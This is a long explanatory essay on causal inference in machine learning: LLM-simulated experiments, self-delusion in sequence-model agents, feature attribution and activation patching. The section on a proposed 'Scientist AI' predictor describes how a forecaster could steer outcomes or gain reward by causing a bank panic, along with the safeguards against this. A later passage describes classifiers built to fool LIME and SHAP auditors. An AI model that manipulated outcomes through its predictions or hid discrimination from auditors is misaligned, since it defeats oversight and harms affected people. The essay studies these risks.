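A demand curve with the right shape may still give the wrong size of effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of news headlines, models recovered whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared the realism of simulated people's answers with the accuracy of the treatment effects estimated from the same simulated people, and found that the two systematically diverged.

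Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones without correction. First, the model must not have trained on the experiments in question, or its success on them will overstate how well it does on new ones. Second, its errors must not affect the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

The second condition can fail even when the errors are small. Suppose 70 per cent of people buy at a low price and 50 per cent at a high one. A model that outputs 73 and 47 per cent is off by three points at each price, and its errors average zero, but the price effect calculated from its outputs is 26 points instead of 20. Checking this condition requires human data from the new experiment, and a researcher who already had enough of that data would not need the simulation.

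*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify, asks for less. The simulated answers may be wrong, provided researchers can learn from past human data how to convert them into human outcomes. Let W be the treatment, X a person's characteristics, Y* the simulated answer and Y the human one. The researchers fit

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

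to human data and apply it to the simulated answers. This gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. One is surrogacy, which means that once X and Y* are known, W gives no further information about Y. The other is comparability, which means that the relation between simulated and human answers is the same in the new setting and that the old data cover the new cases.

An inverted-U demand curve among simulated shoppers violates surrogacy. Suppose simulated shoppers buy 40 per cent of the time at both $2 and $14, while real shoppers buy 90 per cent of the time at $2 and 30 per cent at $14. A conversion that uses only the simulated rate must return the same estimate for both prices, perhaps 60 per cent. The estimated effect of the price is then zero, however much human data was used to fit the conversion.

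Persson and colleagues tested their method on headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using 417 pairs in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's average predictions showed a drop of 0.045 points, or 39 per cent of the human effect. Two flexible conversion methods increased the estimated drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points. The researchers conclude that conversion closes the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But both estimates are about two-thirds of the human effect, so the data are also consistent with a substantial remaining error.

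Human outcomes from earlier treatments, when they exist, can be used to test a consequence of surrogacy. A failed test counts against the assumption, but passing doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment. Persson and colleagues therefore call experiments on simulated people "correct only by assumption", and point out that the assumptions are hardest to justify for truly novel treatments, where simulation would be most useful.

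### Using simulations to save on human participants

Researchers can avoid relying on these assumptions by collecting some human answers in the new experiment and using them to correct the simulation. Suppose simulated versions of 10,000 people buy a product 60 per cent of the time. The researcher also asks 500 of the real people, and half say they would buy it, while their simulated versions buy it 62 per cent of the time. The model is 12 points too high in this group, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 48 per cent. If the 500 are a random sample, this method, called prediction-powered inference, introduces no bias even if the model is poor.

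A poor model doesn't reduce the number of human participants needed, though. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how much the gap between real and simulated answers varies among the 500 participants. If the model gets the average right but can't predict which shoppers will buy, the gaps vary at least as much as the human answers do, and the 10,000 simulations don't make the estimate more precise.

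In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins in reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies. Each twin simulates a particular person based on their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers then chose a study of political attitudes, where knowing someone's party should help more. Across both tests, newer models and richer personal information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

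Persson and colleagues recommend a larger human pilot when mistakes are expensive or the treatment is unlike earlier ones. Suppose each participant costs $2, and choosing the wrong price would cost a shop $1 for each of its 100,000 customers. A pilot with 500 people that reduces the chance of that mistake from 10 to 4 per cent would cost $1,000 and save $6,000 on average.

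## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A language model that draws unwarranted conclusions about a shopper from the price in a prompt can also draw them from text it has written itself. Language models are sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work, such as a driver's movements and what the driver saw after each one, learns to predict what the expert does next.

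To turn this predictor into an agent, a program carries out the predicted action, adds the action and its result to the record, and runs the model again to predict the next action. The record now contains the model's own actions, whereas every action in the training data came from the expert. An expert's action is often evidence of something the expert knew, and a model that has learned only from experts will treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though they reveal nothing new about the situation.

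### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize and A the number of the opened box. A model fitted to these records gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened next, which is correct. Suppose the program picks at random using these probabilities and opens box 1. If the model treats this as an expert's action, Bayes' rule gives

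P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

and the predicted probability of a prize is 1. It would also have been 1 for box 2. But the program would have opened box 1 half the time wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The probability of a prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The hidden variable Θ causes the difference. In the records, it determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside. When the program chooses, Θ still determines what is inside but no longer affects the choice. If the model also received the value of Θ, the two calculations would agree.

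The records alone do not show which calculation is right. Suppose a stagehand puts the prize in whichever box the player chooses. The records would look the same, but opening box 1 really would guarantee a prize. Ortega and colleagues stress that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure.

### How the error builds up

In a longer task, the error can outweigh the evidence from results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it therefore multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any other arm, by 6. The result of the pull multiplies those odds by 3 if the arm pays out and by 1/3 if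 it doesn't.

| Result of a pull | Change in odds if treated as the expert's choice | Change in odds if treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

When the program treats its own pulls as the expert's, even a losing pull doubles the odds in favour of that arm. In one of three simulated runs with this method, the program pulled the same inferior arm 19 times out of 20. In another it settled mostly on a wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the program treated its pulls as interventions, it mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but the table shows why the first method tends to get stuck.

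The size of the error depends on what the agent can observe. If a driver's camera shows everything that influenced the expert, the expert's actions add little information, and the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

### Correcting the model on its own path

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model while it acts, with an expert who knows Θ watching. The model first gives a probability for each action the expert might take. The program draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the model receives a penalty of

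−log P(expert's action).

The program's action stays in the history and the expert's is discarded. The researchers call this a counterfactual signal because nobody took the expert's action. For observations, they use an ordinary factual signal, −log P(what happened).

In the two-box game, the program opens box 1 in about half of the training runs, wherever the prize is. The prize is in box 1 in half of those runs, so the model learns to assign probability 1/2 to its being there. The choice of box is independent of the hidden variable, as the coin toss was in the revision class.

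They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes these penalties will treat past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence, but they did not train a network to test this. Their simulation of the gambling machine used known probabilities, so it shows the value of the correct calculation but not how well a network would learn it.

The method needs access to an expert, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model took a different action. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden variable may have had a different value there. Even a complete set of recordings has this problem, which Ortega and colleagues did not solve. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls the resulting habit of repeating past actions "latching". It found that imitators trained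 on their own behaviour could cope with hidden information if they had access to the history, while the success of those trained on the expert's behaviour depended heavily on the task.

On-policy self-distillation, a recent training method for language models, has a similar layout. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) explains that one model serves as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which also receives information such as a verified solution, supplies probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a small model's attempt had gone wrong, the teacher could still reach the right answer in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for the student.

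Without the hidden information, the student can't copy this advantage. Under a standard training objective, it can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the teacher might have known. In the two-box game, that average is an even split between the boxes, which is correct but not very useful if the player could first shake them. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so it never demonstrates how to find out. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that robotics researchers have proved that such imitation can produce poor policies.

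### Learning from results without an expert

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a model on the results of its own actions can also remove the false certainty. In the two-box game, half of the model's attempts would end with a frog, and after retraining on them it would no longer predict a prize every time.

They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions of the code are always the same and five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock opens once they have set the last five switches. A small network trained on their games also predicted success after its own guesses, even though it didn't know the code. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. A measure of the gap between its predicted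 and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means no gap, but the share of games in which it found the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, then predicts what a winning player would choose first.

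Among random players, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. Two-thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, and the model will recommend a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond and was again asked for a winning player's move, it would play diamonds in the next two rounds and always win. The model's first move reflects later mistakes that random players make but the model wouldn't. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

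Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this gradually. In the model's first set of games, a third are wins that started with a diamond and a third are wins that started with a heart, so the retrained model chooses each half the time. The next two rounds of retraining raise the share of diamonds to 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite game of this general kind, provided the original players sometimes tried every action and the model observes the full state of the game.

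A test on noughts and crosses partly supports this. A model asked to play like a winner scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the score to 0.83. But the measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but the better play may have had causes other than lower incoherence.

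### Do recent language models still make the error?

In experiments, language models often gave too much weight to their own earlier output. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, usually with advice supposedly from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1 per cent of the time when they showed it. When they showed the answer and gave no advice, the model never changed it. GPT-4o and o1-preview had a similar bias.

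The first answer came from knowledge the model still had, so repeating it gave no new information about the city. This closely resembles the two-box error, although a learned habit of staying consistent could produce the same result. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so they did not always favor their own answers.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether past mistakes cause new ones. A model received a list of words with number values and had to add the value of one word to a running total at each turn. An answer counted as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history made the model less accurate at turn 100. Larger models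 were affected at least as much.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to produce likely continuations, and that a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. The hidden variable would be the writer's competence, as in the card game. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. This may be because they were trained on their own attempts, but the chance to work out each sum afresh could also explain it.

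*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) provides a more recent hint. A model was worse at predicting the next human-written token (a word or part of a word) when part of a human document was replaced with fluent machine-written text than when it was replaced with random tokens. Fluent text can mislead a model about what the human author was going to write, while random tokens don't favor any particular continuation.

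Repeating past actions doesn't prove that a model mistakes them for an expert's. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, cut how often a small model chose actions already frequent in its history from 70 to 35 per cent in one test. But *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that agents trained on gambling-machine tasks did better overall than untrained models, even though they more often stopped exploring too early. These agents may only have learned that sticking with a machine that seems good usually works.

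Models from 2025 therefore probably still treated some of their own output as evidence, but these experiments do not show how much of the effect came from hidden knowledge in the training data. They are also weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, which have had much more training on their own actions.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Publishing a forecast is also an action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies the same distinction to a proposed system called Scientist AI, whose predictor Q estimates the probability of statements about the world. The design represents a published answer by a separate variable, Q̃, so the training questions about the predictor's own outputs have the form

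Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

meaning the probability of y, given x, if the system published q as its answer to a question about a.

Suppose a system is forecasting whether a bank will fail. In old records, a gloomy forecast from a well-informed analyst is evidence that the bank had made bad loans. The system's own forecast is not evidence of bad loans, but publishing it may cause depositors to withdraw their money. Under the requirement, the do term can change only estimates of the future, so publication can raise the estimated chance of withdrawals but not the estimated number of bad loans the bank made last year.

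The proposal calls a published probability consistent if it is still the predictor's answer once its own effect is taken into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

More than one forecast may be correct once published. Suppose that a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if the published risk is below 50 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance otherwise, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 20 and 95 per cent would both be correct. If instead a forecast of 50 per cent or more prompts a rescue that cuts the risk to 10 per cent, and the risk is otherwise 80 per cent, every forecast is wrong once published.

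Separate code, rather than the predictor, selects what to publish by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no consistent forecast exists, the code can publish one that comes close. It can also withhold an answer when the predictor estimates that publishing would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

Training must not reward the predictor for the consequences of its published answers. In the first bank example, a forecast of 20 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.16, and one of 95 per cent has an expected squared error of about 0.05. A system rewarded for accuracy after publication would score better by causing the panic. The proposal is therefore to train the predictor on a fixed set of records, which rules out the kind of feedback that Douglas and colleagues use to make agents more capable. Developers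 may add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

The paper also gives an example in which accuracy places almost no limit on steering. A marker repeatedly moves one step left or right. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25 and 75 per cent, the actual chance equals the forecast, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker towards a chosen point by forecasting 75 per cent when the marker is to the left of it and 25 per cent when it is to the right.

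To prevent this, the proposal requires training to treat symmetrically any futures that were equally likely at the start. A predictor with the same symmetry can't pull the marker towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still pull the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

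### What the safety result assumes

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set threshold even with the safeguards in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Suppose the random predictors that training could start from are grouped by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

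The result depends on whether R and C are small. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and few predictors would make exactly those. It argues that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Its case is also weaker for harms that need only one error, such as a bank run, which a single underestimate of the risk of publishing might start.

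The overall argument works only if a perfect predictor would be safe to use. The paper assumes that the ideal answer, given the available data, would keep the total risk acceptable once the safeguards are applied, although many individually harmless answers could add up to harm. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the system. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data.

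Questions about publication are especially difficult because, before the system's first release, there are no records of how people respond to its forecasts. The paper suggests training on artificial causal models and small test cases in which predictions affect outcomes. The do notation specifies what the predictor should estimate but does not supply the evidence, so it remains an open question whether answers learned from this training would hold for depositors at a real bank.

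## Explaining a model by feeding it altered inputs

A bank may want to know which facts in an application matter most to its credit model, and a regulator may want to check whether the model responds to an applicant's sex. Both can run the model on changed records, but some of these records may describe applicants unlike any real one. At the school where attendance always matched preparation, a record of a well-prepared but absent student would have the same problem.

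### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much a predictor relies on one input. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any model. An analyst measures the predictor's average error on a set of records, then shuffles one column so that each record receives another record's value for that input and keeps its own values for the rest. The analyst then measures the error again without retraining the model. The increase in error is the input's importance.

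Shuffling also breaks the link between that input and the others. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy. After shuffling, the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Suppose a factory's records have two yes-or-no inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if a machine's warning light is on, and the second, x₂, is 1 if its engine is overheating. The light has always worked, so x₁ = x₂ in every record, and both are 1 half the time. The outcome is 1 if the machine breaks down, which happens exactly when the engine overheats. Consider three predictors:

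x₁, x₂, and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂).

Since x₁ − x₂ is zero in every record, all three predictors give the same outputs and make no errors. If an analyst shuffles x₂, half the records receive the wrong value of x₂. The first predictor ignores x₂, so its error stays at zero. The second is wrong by 1 in half the records, so its average squared error is 0.5. The third outputs 101 for a cool engine with the light on and −100 for an overheating engine with the light off. It is wrong by 100 in half the records, so its average squared error is 5,000.

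### Dividing credit for one prediction

Shapley values explain a single output. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members, and a program called SHAP made them popular in machine learning. The calculation starts from the predictor's average output and reveals the inputs of the case one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. With two inputs, the value for the first is

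φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, and v(∅) is the average output. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average.

A predictor can't run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill in the unknown ones. To compute interventional (or marginal) Shapley values, it fills them in from randomly chosen records. To compute conditional Shapley values, it uses only records that match the known inputs. For a machine with its light on, the interventional method draws the engine's state from all machines, half of which are cool. The conditional method draws it only from machines with the light on, all of which are overheating.

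The table gives both kinds of value for an overheating machine with its light on. Every predictor outputs 1 for this machine, and the average output is 0.5. Each cell shows the value for x₁, then the value for x₂.

| Predictor | Permutation importance | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
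| x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | 5,100.5 and 5,000 | 50.5 and −50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Permutation importance and interventional values correctly describe how each function responds when one input changes alone. This would matter if the factory's operators expected bulbs to fail, because the first predictor would then miss breakdowns that the second would catch. As long as the lights work, however, the three predictors' outputs match for every machine, and the figures of 50.5 and −50 don't describe anything that happens in the factory. The figures also don't show what causes breakdowns. Removing the bulb would not keep an overheating machine from breaking down, even though the first predictor relies entirely on the light.

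### How real models respond to impossible records

Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs whose true weights they knew. The first five inputs had equal weights, but the first two were strongly correlated with each other. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, those two ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a 20 per cent larger weight. When all ten inputs were independent, the rankings were correct.

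A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁, so almost no cases had a high x₁ and a low x₂. A random forest has to base its prediction for such a case on training cases that resemble it in one input or the other. Its prediction therefore changes with x₂, and shuffling x₂ makes it look important even though it is irrelevant. Neural networks erred less predictably, and a hundred networks trained in the same way disagreed much more in regions with almost no training cases than among the real cases.

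Linear models kept the correct ranking in these simulations, but they can fail badly when the analyst adds products of inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to Boston house prices. It was the most accurate of their three models on test data, with an R² of 0.92. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, the Shapley value of the tax rate was 448, because the calculation used impossible houses, including one with a predicted price of about −1,000. Their random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

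One remedy is to shuffle an input only among records that are otherwise similar. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by putting all the inputs on a common scale, predicting each one from the others, and shuffling only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. In the regression, this reduced the importance of the share of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72. The method preserves the links between inputs exactly only if those links follow a mathematical form called a Gaussian copula.

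Another remedy is to remove the input, train a new model and see how much accuracy drops. This avoids impossible records, but it tests whether the input adds information that the others lack, which is a different question. In the factory, a new model without the light would use the engine's state, and one without the engine's state would use the light. Both inputs would get an importance of zero, although a model with neither could only guess. Hooker and Mentch found a milder case in bicycle hire records, where temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they retrained the model after shuffling. The season and the month probably supply much of the same information as temperature, so its low rank doesn't mean that cyclists ignore the weather.

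### Interventional or conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional values are the right ones. They distinguish the real properties of a case from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Whatever causes what in the world, the numbers entered cause the output, and setting some of them while drawing the rest at random is an intervention on the program:

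E[output | do(inputs in S = x)] = E[f(x, other inputs drawn at random)].

They object to conditional values mainly because these can give credit to an input the predictor never uses. In the table, the engine's state gets a value of 0.25 for a predictor that uses only the light.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values, objecting that interventional values can differ between predictors that behave identically on all real data. They also generated data in which 20 inputs normally agree, and trained a program to detect outliers, in which the first five inputs disagree with the rest. The program made no errors, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five inputs highest. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when they had more,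 because mixing inputs from different records had itself created outliers. Conditional values failed far less often.

The choice between interventional and conditional values matters when checking a model for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people had high incomes, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the input for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value barely changed. Both values are accurate, because the network no longer responded to that input but its predictions still reflected sex through other inputs. A regulator concerned about outcomes would want the conditional value, though it doesn't show whether the other inputs are stand-ins for sex or are justified in their own right.

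A classifier can also be designed to deceive these explainers. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can discriminate against real people but behave differently on an explainer's artificial inputs, so that the explanation looks harmless. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor can also avoid artificial inputs by directly comparing the classifier's decisions about real people.

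Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. To represent rejected loan applicants, they moved the highest-ranked inputs in each application to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings than with conditional ones. This was bound to happen, because their model was linear, and the interventional value of an input in a linear model is

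φ = β(x − μ),

where β is the input's weight and μ its average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when the input moves to its average. The test shows how to change the model's output but, as with the advice to job applicants, not whether the person becomes more likely to repay.

The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional values spread credit to the others. This is useful for deciding which genes to test next, but a correlated gene can receive credit without affecting the response.

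A third kind of Shapley value accounts for how the inputs affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates an input's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other inputs. In the factory, overheating turns on the light, so the engine would get indirect credit from the predictor that uses only the light. The light would get no credit from the predictor that uses only the engine, because switching on a light does not heat an engine. To calculate these values, the analyst has to know which input causes which.

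Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the dispute "not a settled matter" and treats the two kinds of value as answers to different questions. Recent versions of widely used software compute interventional values by default. Conditional values are harder to compute because the analyst must estimate how the unknown inputs depend on every possible set of known ones, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million such sets. Explanations that use unrealistic inputs may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each unknown input separately, which breaks even more of the links between inputs.

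### From an explanation to a business decision

Even a perfect explanation of a predictor can lead to a bad decision. Eleanor Dillon, SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, and three colleagues illustrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* with a simulated company that wants customers to renew their subscriptions. They trained a model to predict renewals and used SHAP to explain it. The three most important inputs were the customer's discount, the money spent on advertising to them, and the number of bugs they had reported.

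| Input | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None, although encountering bugs reduces renewals |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. Sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. These patterns help the finance department forecast revenue, but a manager who treated them as causal would cut discounts and might leave bugs unfixed. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. The company spends more on advertising to frequent users and after product upgrades, both of which are associated with renewal, so advertising spending acts as a proxy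 for them in the model. The model estimates the effect of the economy correctly because, in the simulation, the economy is unrelated to the other inputs and to any hidden variables.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising result with double machine learning. One model predicts advertising from the other inputs, and a second predicts renewal from the same inputs. A third tests whether the unexplained part of advertising predicts the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence that advertising affects renewal. The same method still gave a large negative effect for discounts, because the company had not recorded how much each customer needed the product. To learn the effect of discounts, the company would have to randomise them or find some natural source of randomness.

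### Simplified copies of a model

Researchers also explain a network by building a simpler version that people can understand and checking that it gives the same outputs. This agreement, like test accuracy, may not extend to new inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to predict which type of bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the part of the model that uses information from earlier brackets, cutting its description of each bracket from 32 numbers to as few as four. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated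 how well the original handled them.

Another simplification made the model look back at only one earlier bracket. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so a simplification that matches the original on one kind of new data may not match it on another.

Friedman and colleagues saw similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The largest gaps came when a model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. With one component simplified, a model made the same prediction as the original for 75 per cent of the characters in these names in Java, but for as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting within Java caused no noticeable gap. The researchers suggest that simplification keeps the features that vary most in familiar data and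 drops weaker ones that matter only in new situations. They simplified one component at a time in small models, so their figures may not carry over to large ones.

### Editing a prompt

To test whether a language model responds to some fact, analysts usually edit the prompt. For example, they change a patient from male to female and see whether the diagnosis changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1 per cent of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 per cent figure does not by itself show gender bias.

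An edit changes the wording as well as the fact, and language models are sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because larger edits have larger effects. A small model asked whether patients could look after themselves at home reversed 6 per cent of its answers when paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the text, and 14 per cent when they changed 60 per cent.

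They used this comparison to re-examine an earlier study, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the smaller of two Llama models and edits that made the patient's language more colourful, and none involved gender. The method can detect strong effects, since changing the patient's gender reversed 87 per cent of one model's answers and 96 per cent of the other's when the question was "Is this patient male?"

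Counting changed answers can still miss a bias. Suppose that paraphrasing 100 prompts makes a model withdraw treatment from seven patients and offer it to seven others, while changing the patients from male to female makes it withdraw treatment from 14 and offer it to none. Both edits change 14 answers, but only the second pattern puts women at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the effect using biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the gender in a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent bias. This edit rarely changed the answer, because the model usually favoured one profession by a much wider margin. Gender changes reversed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

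The medical re-examination used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects. Some paraphrases may also have altered the medical meaning, which would make the baseline too high. So although the results undermine the earlier evidence that gender affects these models' medical advice, they don't show that it has no effect.

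## Explaining a network by overwriting its internal activity

Researchers can also intervene inside a model while it runs. At each step, a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called its activity, and a program can replace some of them before the calculation continues. The prompt stays the same, so changing a fact this way doesn't also change the wording. But the new activity may be a combination of numbers that no real input produces, like the factory records that shuffling created.

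### Copying activity from one run to another

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save one component's activity during the Eiffel Tower run, then use it to replace that component's activity during the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

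Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation. Suppose a network calculates (a + b) × c, and a researcher thinks it first works out the sum s = a + b. The base run has a = 1, b = 2 and c = 10, so the output is 30. The source run has a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, so the output is 35. If the researcher copies the activations that carry s from the source run into the base run, the output should be 7 × 10 = 70, which differs from the output of both original runs.

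Finding what carries s can be hard, because networks often spread one quantity over many numbers. Suppose the network's activity h consists of the two numbers s + c and s − c. It is (13, −7) in the base run and (12, 2) in the source run. Copying only the first number gives (12, −7), which corresponds to s = 2.5 and c = 9.5, and the output is 23.75. The researcher can instead copy along a direction d of length 1:

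h_patched = h_base + [d · (h_source − h_base)] d.

With d = (1, 1)/√2, the patched activity is (17, −3). This corresponds to s = 7 and c = 10, and the output is 70.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts d until patched runs give the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the output matches the prediction. If this accuracy is high, they usually conclude that the network computes s and stores it along d. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an accuracy of 100 per cent makes the hypothesised algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed.

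That condition matters because researchers usually want to know how the unpatched network works. To infer that from a patched run, they have to assume that the patched activity resembles the activity on some real input.

### Combinations that never occur naturally

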